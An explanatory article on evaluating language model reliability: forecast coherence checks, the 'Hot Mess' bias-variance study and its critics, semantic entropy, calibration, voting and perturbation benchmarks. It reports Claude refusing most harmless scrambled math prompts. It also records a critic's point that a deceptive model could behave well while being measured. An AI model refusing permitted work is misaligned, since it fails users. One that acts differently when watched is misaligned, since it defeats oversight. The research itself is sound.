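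1. When questions are related in a certain way, their true answers must be related in a matching way. A football team can't win the World Cup without surviving the group stage, so its chance of surviving must be at least as high as its chance of winning.
2. The questions put to the model are related in that way.
3. The model's answers are not related in the matching way.

At least one answer is therefore wrong, however capable the model is, but the argument alone isn't enough to tell which. In practice the second premise is often the weakest, because some paraphrases and negations are faulty. The first premise can fail if a forecast influences what it predicts, as when a warning leads people to prevent an accident.

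Calling a probability wrong also takes some care, since one dry day doesn't refute a 60% chance of rain. But no evidence could justify giving both a 60% chance of rain and a 50% chance of no rain, and some pair of probabilities that adds up to 100% would have a better average score whether or not it rained.

The argument applies even to superhuman systems, such as the chess program Leela Chess Zero, which rates positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board can't change who is winning. If the program rates two equivalent boards differently, even a beginner can tell that at least one rating is wrong without knowing the right one. Fluri and colleagues tested 200,000 such positions and found that the ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases.

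Language models did much worse. GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to less than 80% or more than 120% in 10.9% of pairs. In a test of bail decisions, for 78 of 1,560 suspects, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused bail but granted it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) turned the proposal into a benchmark with ten kinds of check. One concerns conditional probabilities. If a party has a 50% chance of winning an election and a 40% chance of cutting taxes if it wins, the chance that it wins and cuts taxes must be 20%.

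Paleka and colleagues' benchmark also measures a bettor's guaranteed profit, but its pricing rule penalises errors more heavily near 0% and 100%. For example, suppose a model gives an event and its opposite probabilities of 60% and 50%, which add up to 110%, or 89% and 1%, which add up to 90%. Both totals are 10 points away from 100%, and Andrews and Sarkar's measure is 0.05 for both pairs. Under Paleka and colleagues' rule, the profit is about 0.010 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second. Each of the benchmark's checks covers only a few questions, whereas Andrews and Sarkar test every relation within a set at once.

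Paleka and colleagues counted a check as failed if the violation was at least as large as in the 60% and 50% case. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed 58% of the checks on an event and its opposite for questions from forecasting websites.

Such checks varied widely in how well they predicted accuracy. For the conditional check, the correlation between violations and Brier scores was 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions made from news articles. For the check on an event and its opposite, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the forecasters that violated this check more tended to be slightly more accurate. Evaluators can therefore use coherence as an early indication of accuracy, but only if they have confirmed the link for similar questions and models.

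### Coherent and wrong

Coherent probabilities can still be inaccurate. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. This forecaster is coherent but will almost certainly be wrong. Measuring calibration can expose this kind of error, but only once the outcomes are known.

Uninformative answers can also pass a narrow consistency test. Paleka and colleagues note that answering 50% to every question passes their checks on paraphrases and opposites. This strategy satisfies seven of their ten conditions in all. It would fail on the stock questions, where the probabilities of four mutually exclusive ranges would add up to 200%. Testing a wider set of related questions makes it harder for uninformative answers to pass, but it can't rule out forecasts that are consistent but wrong.

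Dragonevskiy saw something similar when training small models to avoid Dutch books. Training greatly reduced the profit a bettor could make from the models' probabilities for questions and their negations, but in half the runs the models ended up giving uninformative answers. Adding a term that rewarded calibration solved this. A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, showed almost no measured incoherence but was almost certain of its answers to most questions, which suggests that it had become coherent partly by becoming overconfident.

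Making a model's probabilities consistent on one logical relation may not make them consistent on others. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question alongside its opposite, the rate of large violations between opposites fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but the rate between paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asked GPT-4o-mini related questions and adjusted its answers to be consistent with each other. The forecaster became more consistent on the relations used in the adjustment, but it did not reliably become more consistent on others or more accurate.

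This does not conflict with the proof about Brier scores, which concerns the average over a whole set of questions. In the rain example, the correction lowers the estimated chance of rain from 60% to 55%. If it rains, that answer is worse than before, but the average score for the pair is still better.

### Are these probabilities beliefs?

Philosophers first used Dutch books to argue about people's degrees of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes a common objection that a person with incoherent beliefs can avoid losing money by refusing to bet. Many philosophers therefore treat the sure loss as a sign of inconsistency rather than as the harm itself. This interpretation also suits language models because they have no money to lose.

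Researchers disagree about whether models have degrees of belief. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, find it plausible that they do but consider the evidence inconclusive. They also doubt that current methods would measure such beliefs correctly. One method is to ask a model the same question 100 times and treat 95 identical answers as 95% confidence. But lowering the sampling temperature makes the answers more uniform without changing anything the model has learned.

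In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) ask instead whether attributing beliefs to a model helps predict what it does. They gave models 16 prompts about each case, for example whether a patient had kidney disease. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to order a test. They inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable.

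This suggests that it is useful to describe strong models as having beliefs, at least for yes-or-no uncertainties like these. It doesn't settle whether they have beliefs in the sense that people do.

Andrews and Sarkar's measure assesses only what the model tells its users, so it does not depend on what is going on inside the model. If one user plans around a 60% chance of rain and another around a 50% chance of no rain, the model has given them forecasts that can't both be right.

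The measure assumes that the answers should fit together. A model asked to play an optimist and then a pessimist can reasonably give different probabilities, so Andrews recommends assigning one role for a whole set of questions.

Dragonevskiy describes a less obvious case. Suppose a model learns from two groups of authors who disagree about a claim, and those who accept it wrote 80% of the formal texts but only 20% of the informal ones. A model that imitates these texts perfectly will give the claim a probability of 80% when asked formally and 20% when asked informally. Both probabilities accurately predict what a text in that style would say. But a user's style is not evidence of whether the claim is true, so the two probabilities are incoherent as answers to the user's question.

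## Consistent errors and scattered errors

A model can give the same wrong answer every time. Suppose the last train leaves at 23:05, but a model that learned last year's timetable gives 23:40 on every run. Another model gives 23:05 on six runs out of ten and 23:40 on the other four. Repeating the question can expose scattered errors like the second model's, but not consistent errors like the first's.

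### Splitting error into bias and variance

Statisticians divide error into two parts. Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one, and variance is the spread of individual answers around their average. Textbooks usually apply this to many models trained on different data, but it also works for a single fixed model that answers the same question many times. With squared error,

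error = bias² + variance.

Suppose a model answers a two-option question correctly on 60% of runs. Each run scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the target is 1.

- **Error** is the average squared distance from the target: 0.6 × 0² + 0.4 × 1² = 0.40.
- **Squared bias** compares the average score, 0.6, with the target: (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16.
- **Variance** is the average squared distance from the average score: 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24.

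Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, here 0.24/0.40, or 0.60. It ranges from 0, where the errors are the same every time, to 1, where the answers are right on average and all the error comes from scatter. Despite the name, it does not measure whether stated probabilities are consistent with each other.

For a set of questions, error-incoherence is the sum of the variances divided by the sum of the errors. Systems A and B from earlier are both 90% accurate. System A always solves the same 90 of 100 tasks, so its error-incoherence is 0. System B has a 90% chance of solving each task, so its error-incoherence is 0.90.

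### The "Hot Mess" study

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this measure in *The Hot Mess of AI* to study how advanced AI is likely to fail. A model's errors would be mostly bias if it steadily pursued the wrong goal and mostly variance if it failed unpredictably. The work came out of an Anthropic fellowship programme. The main models studied, Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, date from 2025.

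The tasks included multiple-choice questions on graduate-level science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and questions about safety, such as whether a model would accept changes to its objectives. The researchers generally collected at least 30 samples per question. For GPQA and MMLU, they used ten prompts, each with a different set of example questions, and ran each prompt three times, so the variance comes partly from differences between prompts and partly from differences between identical runs.

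Error-incoherence rose in every setting as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to need longer reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared runs on the same question. Runs with longer-than-median reasoning had substantially higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, but similar accuracy. Turning up a model's reasoning setting, however, slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

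Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate on all groups of MMLU questions. Error-incoherence fell with model size on easy questions, but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that searches step by step for the minimum of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance.

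### How far the measure depends on accuracy

In the two-option example, error-incoherence equals the success rate, 0.60. With a success rate of p, the error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p), so the variance's share of the error is p. Error-incoherence can therefore rise because the model has improved. If its success rate goes from 60% to 90%, its error falls from 0.40 to 0.10 and its error-incoherence rises from 0.60 to 0.90.

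Whether this carries over to the study depends on which of its three decompositions one uses:

- **Brier score.** This adds up the squared error over all the options. With two options, the share is still exactly p. With more, it is p if all the wrong answers fall on one option and higher if they scatter. At a success rate of 60% with four options, it ranges from 0.60 to 0.73.
- **Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.** This is the study's main decomposition for multiple-choice questions, and it uses logarithms of probabilities. The equality fails here. If the model simply picks one of two options, the share is close to 1 for success rates clearly above one half, and about p/(1 − p) below it. A 60% success rate gives almost 1 and a 40% rate gives about 0.67. The share still depends only on the success rate, but not in a straight line.
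- **0/1 error.** This only counts right and wrong answers. Hägele and colleagues do not compute a share for it, because its bias and variance cannot be averaged separately over many questions.

The link is weaker when models write a probability for each option, as the commercial models did in the main multiple-choice results. A model that writes 60% for the right option on every run has no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.

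This dependence on accuracy does not explain the finding about reasoning length. On a single two-option question, lower accuracy means lower error-incoherence, but the study found higher error-incoherence on harder questions. The longer and shorter runs it compared also had similar accuracy. The dependence is a bigger problem when comparing models of different sizes, because their accuracy differs.

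### Criticism and replies

In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM argued that the measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost entirely incoherent, even though it is rarely wrong. A broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent.

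One co-author agreed that the word "incoherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. Another co-author, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, accepted that parts of the accompanying blog post were sloppy and apologised, but defended the paper. In the revised post, Hägele and colleagues specify that they mean incoherence in errors and say its relationship with model intelligence is inconsistent.

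RobertM also thought the paper was selective in emphasising that larger models are more incoherent. With Google's Gemma 3 models, error-incoherence fell with size in four of five difficulty groups. Sohl-Dickstein replied that incoherence clearly rose with intelligence in two of the paper's three main comparisons. However, one of those was the artificial search task, and the other was a survey in which people ranked AI models, humans, animals and organisations by intelligence and coherence. The evidence from ordinary language models is mixed. It supports the claim that making models larger does not reliably lower error-incoherence, but not the claim that larger size generally raises it.

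In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) found a variance share that did grow with size, from 31% in a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to 49% in one with 14 billion. But this split compares a model's next-token probabilities with those of a stronger model. It does not measure how the model's answers vary between runs, so it does not settle the dispute.

One commenter called the finding about reasoning length obvious, because models make more mistakes on harder tasks. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* objects to the comparison of runs on the same question. A short argument might support only one or two of the options, while a long one could support several. The extra variance would then come from the question, not from how the model reasons. The correlation would still hold, but it would not show that longer reasoning causes more scattered errors.

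The deepest disagreement is about how future AI will fail. Hägele and colleagues suggest that its failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM replied that the experiments give no meaningful evidence for this, partly because a deceptive model could behave well while researchers were measuring it. Sohl-Dickstein argued that deception would appear as bias, since the model would consistently produce an outcome that nobody wanted. That is true only if the test brings out the deceptive behaviour. Sohl-Dickstein also expects trends measured in small systems to predict the errors of very capable ones better than thought experiments do.

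### Disagreement as a warning sign

Variation between runs can also be a sign that an answer may be wrong. The simplest method, self-consistency, is to ask a model the same question several times, take the most common answer, and treat the level of agreement as a measure of confidence.

Researchers often test such a signal with a score called AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1.

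Counting agreement is harder when answers are whole sentences, because "It leaves at 23:05" and "The last train is at five past eleven" mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solved this by grouping answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. If the groups contain shares q₁, q₂, …, qₘ of the answers, then

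semantic entropy = −(q₁ ln q₁ + q₂ ln q₂ + … + qₘ ln qₘ).

If ten differently worded answers all mean 23:05, they form one group and the entropy is 0. If six mean 23:05 and four mean 23:40, the entropy is 0.67. Treating each wording as a different answer would give 2.30 in both cases.

Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a version that ignored meaning. It can still group answers badly. A model asked when a television service launched sometimes gave the exact date and sometimes only the year, and the method wrongly flagged this as uncertainty. Results also vary between tests, and in *BEACON* (2026) semantic entropy alone had an AUROC of only 0.595.

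Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, tried to change low-confidence answers by changing the context. Their cross-contextual check puts a relevant but uninformative sentence before the question. For example, a problem about the number of visitors to Buckingham Palace might begin, "Many tourists visited the ancient castle during the weekend." They ran each question 30 times with such sentences and 30 times without, and treated a smaller shift in the distribution of answers as a sign of higher confidence.

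These are the average AUROC values for 16 models:

| Benchmark | Repeating the question | Paraphrasing it | Asking for confidence | Changing the context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.532 | 0.917 |
| FActScore (long factual texts) | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.496 | 0.873 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.528 | 0.847 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.490 | 0.823 |
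| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.542 | 0.722 |
| MMLU (high-school statistics) | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.496 | 0.597 |

Changing the context was the best method on all six benchmarks, but it beat simple repetition by only 0.015 to 0.079. On the statistics questions, it was only slightly better than guessing. Wu and colleagues warn that "a model can be consistent and still wrong," and they found many statistics questions on which this happened.

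### Steady errors pass the test

The model with last year's timetable has a semantic entropy of 0, the same as a model that always gives the right time. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not help with systematic errors like this.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, called an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as the model's wrong answer at temperature zero. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy detected other errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but self-consistent ones with an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54. It can do worse than guessing (0.5) because the samples for a self-consistent error all agree in meaning, while those for a right answer sometimes vary a little and so get a higher entropy score.

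Tan and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. Larger models made far fewer scattered errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. This agrees with Hägele and colleagues' finding that, on easy questions, error-incoherence falls as model size increases. Checking for disagreement may therefore catch a smaller share of a model's errors as the model improves.

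Reasoning may also make errors more consistent. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared the same models with reasoning on and off, using 74,944 samples. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when reasoning was on.

This does not necessarily conflict with the "Hot Mess" study by Hägele and colleagues. Althoubi compared reasoning with no reasoning, and looked only at whether wrong answers matched. "Hot Mess" compared longer with shorter reasoning, and its measure also counts switches between right and wrong answers.

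In a long text, one scattered error can lead to consistent ones. Once a model has invented a fact, it writes the following sentences as if that fact were true. Chakrabarti found nearly four times as many of these later fabrications as first ones, and their semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower.

Consistent errors matter most to users who can tolerate few mistakes. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) had small models decline to answer when entropy was too high. In one test on biomedical questions, the error rate among the remaining answers stayed well above the researchers' strict targets. They got closer by adding a small classifier, trained on labelled examples, that estimates from the model's internal activity whether its answer is right.

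A different language model can also help. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors.

### Calibration and discrimination

A well-calibrated model may still not help a user find its mistakes. Suppose Models C and D each answer 100 questions and get 75 right.

| | Confidence | Answers | Right |
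|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 75% | 100 | 75 |
| Model D, surer answers | 95% | 60 | 57 |
| Model D, less sure answers | 45% | 40 | 18 |

Both models are perfectly calibrated, because their confidence matches their success rate at every level. But only Model D has discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Its AUROC is 0.82, compared with 0.50 for Model C. A user with time to check 40 answers would find about ten of Model C's 25 errors by picking answers at random, but 22 of Model D's 25 by checking the 40 answers it was less sure of.

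A model can also discriminate perfectly between right and wrong answers and still be badly calibrated. If it gives every right answer 99% confidence and every wrong one 98%, its AUROC is 1, but it is far too confident if only 75% of its answers are right.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a simulation in which the signal was well calibrated but only weakly separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.71). Cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant also discarding 52% of the right answers.

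A model can be well calibrated on one task and overconfident on another. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy. But in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), which tested agents on answering questions, the same model's stated confidence was about 98% and its accuracy was about 82%. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) also found that the most accurate of the 15 models it tested was not the best calibrated.

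It also matters when a model is asked how confident it is. According to *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence had an AUROC of 0.500 on mathematics when the model stated it before solving the problem, and 0.791 afterwards.

### What voting can and cannot repair

The simplest remedy for scattered errors is to combine several runs. Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's probabilities over groups of up to 32 runs. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and bias stayed the same. In the earlier two-option example, averaging four runs would cut the variance from 0.24 to 0.06 but leave the squared bias at 0.16.

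A majority vote can do better than averaging because it returns only the most common answer. If a model is right 60% of the time on a two-option question, the majority of five independent runs is right 68% of the time, and the majority of 101 runs is right about 98% of the time. But voting amplifies whichever answer is more likely, so if the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time with five runs and about 2% with 101.

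With more than two possible answers, the right one can win a vote without a majority. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a model that is right only 30% of the time but whose wrong answers are diverse. The right answer wins a large enough vote if seven wrong answers each have a 10% chance, but loses if a single wrong answer has the full 70%. Reasoning could therefore make voting less effective by making wrong answers more alike, even as it improves accuracy.

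The same guide reports that in an early test, voting over 40 runs per problem raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B on school mathematics from 56.5% to 74.4%. But a higher average can hide losses on individual problems. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), voting raised the average accuracy of two small models on 198 hard science problems, from 34.2% to 36.9% for a Qwen model and from 27.3% to 31.3% for a Llama model, but it reduced the chance of a right answer on 57% of the problems for Qwen and 66% for Llama. The averages still rose because a few large gains outweighed many smaller losses.

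Voting over nine runs would raise System B's accuracy from 90% to about 99.9%. It would leave System A's accuracy at 90%, because System A gets the same ten tasks wrong on every run.

Adding voters does not help with mistakes they share. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, as the number of voters grows, the error rate of a vote between two options approaches the probability of a situation where each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If the correlation between voters is 0.1, their vote varies at least as much as a vote of ten independent voters, no matter how many are added. Votes from different models can help, but only if their errors differ.

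Giving confident answers more weight doesn't solve the problem either. Althoubi tested this in 280 combinations of method, dataset and model, and none was reliably better than a plain vote. Another option is to overrule the majority when further reasoning or a check points to a different answer. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) recommends counting the wrong answers this corrects separately from the right answers it makes wrong, because overall accuracy shows only the difference between the two.

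Voting also requires that a task can be repeated. Before leaving for the station, a user can ask nine times when the train departs, but an agent that has already sent a payment or deleted a file can't always undo the action and try again.

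## Performance on unusual inputs

A model that reliably answers ordinary questions may still fail on unfamiliar kinds of questions. A distribution shift occurs when the inputs a model receives differ in kind from those it was trained or tested on. For example, a model tested on exam questions faces a distribution shift when a patient describes chest pain in slang, or when a customer leaves out the order number needed to answer their question.

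### Collecting rare inputs or changing ordinary ones

One approach is to collect unusual inputs from real users, such as customer messages full of typing errors. These are realistic, but they seldom come with a clean version for comparison. If people who type carelessly also tend to have more urgent problems, a model's lower score on their messages may reflect the problems rather than the typing. Rare inputs are also hard to find in large numbers, and someone has to work out the right answer to each.

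The other approach is perturbation, a controlled change to an ordinary input. Researchers can add typing errors to 1,000 questions with known answers and test the model on both versions. Any difference in accuracy beyond run-to-run variation then comes from the typing errors. But the changed inputs may not resemble anything people send.

A common way to summarise such a test is

retained accuracy = (accuracy on changed inputs) / (accuracy on original inputs).

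A model that answers 90% of clean questions correctly and 45% of those with typing errors retains 50% of its accuracy. This ratio doesn't show how accurate the model was on clean questions. A model that falls from 98% to 93.1% and one that falls from 50% to 47.5% both retain 95% of their accuracy, but the first model's error rate more than triples, from 2% to 6.9%, while the second's rises only from 50% to 52.5%.

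A single ratio also describes only one strength of perturbation. Suppose testers misspell a growing share of the words in each question:

| Words misspelled | 0% | 2% | 4% | 6% | 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model E's accuracy | 90% | 90% | 89% | 87% | 45% |
| Model F's accuracy | 90% | 79% | 68% | 56% | 45% |

Both models retain 50% at the highest level, but the full rows, which researchers plot as degradation curves, show how different they are. Model F declines gradually, which safety engineers usually prefer, but Model E is the better choice if customers rarely misspell more than 6% of their words.

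### One irrelevant clause

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 questions from the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers, making 50 test sets. Google's Gemma 2 9B scored over 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst. Of 25 models, 21 had a score on the original questions above the centre of their scores on the new ones, possibly because the originals had leaked into the training data.

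Their best-known test added a clause to each problem that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average." The answer is 44 + 58 + 88, or 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Every model tested was less accurate on such problems, and the accuracy of Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini fell by more than 65%.

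Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models match patterns from their training instead of reasoning formally. The kiwi answers fit that account, but the test doesn't establish how models reason, because a pupil who has learned that every number in a school exercise matters could make the same mistake.

### Newer models on the same problems

In *GSM-SEM* (May 2026), Singh, Tu and colleagues went further and changed the story of each problem while keeping its numbers and calculation. For example, a plague that infects people might become a rumour that spreads. They applied this to GSM8K and two question sets derived from it, GSM-Symbolic and GSM-Plus. GSM-Plus mixes several kinds of change. They tested 14 model settings, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with at least five runs per question.

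| Questions | Average change from GSM8K accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| GSM8K, paraphrased | −1.2 |
| GSM8K, new story | −4.0 |
| GSM-Symbolic | −2.4 |
| GSM-Symbolic, new story | −8.3 |
| GSM-Plus | −5.4 |
| GSM-Plus, new story | −13.5 |

GPT-5.1 lost about 18 points on the last set, whether its reasoning setting was minimal or medium.

These drops probably overstate the effect of a new story. The researchers first had three older models answer the new questions, then discarded many of the questions on which all three agreed, judging them likely to be too easy. The original questions were not filtered this way. With the strictest version of the filter, the average drop reached about 28%.

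Some rewrites changed the math as well as the story. In one version of a shopping problem, a customer has $1,100, buys four snacks at 25 cents each, spends the rest on $1 snacks and keeps $11. In another, Priya "spent $1100" and ended up with 1% of her money as change. The intended answer is 1,088 of the $1 items, but anyone who takes "spent" literally will get 1,099.

Memorisation may explain part of the drop. The same treatment lowered accuracy by about 5% on a benchmark from 2022, but not at all on one from November 2025, which models are less likely to have seen in training. However, the benchmarks also test different skills.

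*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, August 2026) produced degradation curves using 4,473 variants of the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic. The variants fall into seven families, such as typing errors, formatting and irrelevant sentences, each with five levels. A model's "Collapse Point" in a family is the lowest level at which its accuracy falls below 80% of its accuracy on the original problems.

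Typing errors made only one of the four models collapse, the small phi4-mini. Irrelevant sentences made only GPT-4o-mini collapse, at the weakest level, while phi4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the reasoning model o4-mini stayed above the threshold at every level. Irrelevant text therefore seems a smaller problem than it was in 2024, although Golsefid's added sentences may be easier to ignore than a clause about the kiwis themselves.

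Across all families, accuracy fell steeply at the highest level. O4-mini dropped from 98% on the original problems to 65%, GPT-4o-mini from 89% to 41%, and phi4-mini from 72% to 41%. This was mainly due to questions with an impossible premise, where the right response is to object. Golsefid placed these at level five, but the levels in that family are different kinds of question. They therefore don't form a meaningful degradation curve, which requires each step to be a stronger version of the same change.

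The ratio can be misleading. GPT-4o-mini and phi4-mini both ended at 41% accuracy, but phi4-mini retained 57% of its original accuracy and GPT-4o-mini only 46%, because phi4-mini started with lower accuracy.

### Thirteen ways to scramble a problem

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, April 2026) uses much stranger perturbations. It scrambles problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics competitions in 13 ways that a short program can reverse exactly.

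| Type of change | Versions |
|---|---|
| Altered words | Insert "not not" before numbers and adjectives; replace words with their opposites and define the swap; wrap words in invented labels |
| Two problems mixed together | Alternate them line by line, word by word or symbol by symbol |
| Reversed order | Reverse the sentences, the words, or the letters within each word ("eht tsal niart") |
| Text arranged in a shape | Zigzag across several rows; run around a rectangle; snake along rows; snake along columns |

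For every change except "not not", which needs no explanation, the prompt described the change in plain English and told the model to restore the text before solving the problem. The researchers tested three commercial models and five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They ran each problem 8 times on the commercial models and 16 times on the open-weight ones.

| Model | Average drop in accuracy |
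|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 47% |
| Nemotron-7B | 53% |

The largest average drop is 54%, according to the paper's abstract. The drops appear to be relative to each model's original score, since some individual drops reach 100%.

All the models did fairly well on altered words. The open-weight models did worse on reversed text and shapes, and Qwen3 and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved none when two problems alternated symbol by symbol. The share of the 2024 problems that Gemini solved fell from 99% when the text snaked along rows to 65% when it snaked along columns, and Qwen3's share fell from 16% to about 1%.

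### Refusals, unfinished answers and decoding

Claude's large drop came from refusing most of the prompts that involved rearranged symbols, not from wrong answers. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified scrambled text as a disguised attack, but they did not test this.

A refusal fails a user with a harmless problem, but it doesn't show that the model is bad at mathematics. It also usually does less harm than a wrong answer, because the user knows to look elsewhere. Evaluators can report accuracy both on all problems and on only those the model attempted. If a model refuses 55 of 100 problems and solves 43 of the other 45, these figures are 43% and 96%. The second may overstate the model's ability if the model tends to refuse the harder problems.

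Golikov and colleagues also counted an answer as a failure if it reached the limit of 32,000 tokens. That is reasonable from the perspective of a user waiting for a result, but an unfinished answer doesn't show that the model would have failed with a higher limit. The model also has to use some of its tokens to restore scrambled text before answering.

The 32,000-token limit matters more for some results than others. On text arranged around a rectangle, Nemotron-7B averaged 27,000 tokens and solved nothing, so many of its runs probably hit the limit. Qwen3 averaged 13,000 tokens on text in columns. At most 41% of its runs could have reached the limit, even if the rest had produced no text, so the limit cannot explain most of its failures. Rerunning the unfinished problems with a higher limit would show how many the models could solve.

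A scrambled problem has the same answer as the original, but the model has to restore the text before solving it. If it restores half the problems correctly and solves 90% of those, its accuracy is 45%, even though its mathematics is as good as before. Golikov and colleagues conclude that the open-weight models' reasoning is overfitted to standard text. Their main test supports the narrower claim that these models often fail when they have to restore a text and solve a problem in one answer. Scoring the restored text separately would show which step went wrong.

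### Several problems in a row

To remove the need for decoding, Golikov and colleagues gave models several unrelated, unscrambled problems in one prompt and scored only the last. They raised the token limit to 128,000. All five open-weight models, from 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, were less accurate on the last problem when others came before it. The commercial models lost less accuracy, but the researchers tested them only with one problem and with four because of the cost.

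Golikov and colleagues propose a cause involving attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. In the open-weight models they could inspect, 10% to 16.5% of the attention in the middle and later layers went to earlier problems while the model worked on the last one. They call this "intra-query attention dilution" and argue that earlier reasoning interferes with later reasoning.

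The measurements are consistent with that but don't prove it. The researchers did not block attention to the earlier problems to see whether accuracy recovered, and the longer text could have caused errors in other ways. Either way, users can avoid the problem by asking each question in a separate conversation.

### Typing errors and informal style

Almost nobody writes in zigzags, so a model's failure on scrambled text is weak evidence of how it performs in everyday use. A model that passes may still fail on ordinary messages, which are odd in other ways.

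Medical messages are a good test because patients write in many styles and a wrong answer can do harm. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages without changing the medical facts and asked four models for advice. The advice on whether to manage the problem at home changed 7.0 percentage points more often with typing errors than when they reran the original message. The increase was 6.4 points with extra spaces and 12.9 points with expressive language, such as "wow" and "really".

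Overall accuracy on these messages stayed about the same, but the models wrongly advised patients to stay at home 4.1 percentage points more often, averaged over nine kinds of change that also included swapping the patient's gender. On a separate set of 1,333 cases, typing errors lowered diagnostic accuracy by about 7 points. However, a program inserted the errors, and the models were from GPT-4's generation.

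Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, compared similar models with 36 medical students and concluded that style affected the models' decisions more than the students'. Their evidence is weaker than it looks because they used mutual information, which measures how well a decision on the original message predicts the decision on the altered one. This score is necessarily low for a model that nearly always gives the same answer, and these models almost never recommended managing at home.

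On that question, a low score doesn't show that a model changed its answers more often. For example, a model that answers no for 98 of 100 patients and never changes its answer scores only 0.10, while a group that answers yes for 40% of patients and changes its answer for 10% of them scores 0.35.

*Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (Zhao and Yang, 2026) identifies two risks with questions from the public. Models may misread important details in everyday language, and may give wrong answers when users unknowingly repeat false health claims.

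Typing errors may matter more when a task is already hard for the model. Golsefid found that they had almost no effect on o4-mini's performance in school mathematics. Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues report in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) that typing errors cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on one olympiad problem from 60% to 30%. They chose that problem as an example of a large drop, so the result doesn't show the average effect.

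### Dialects and indirect requests

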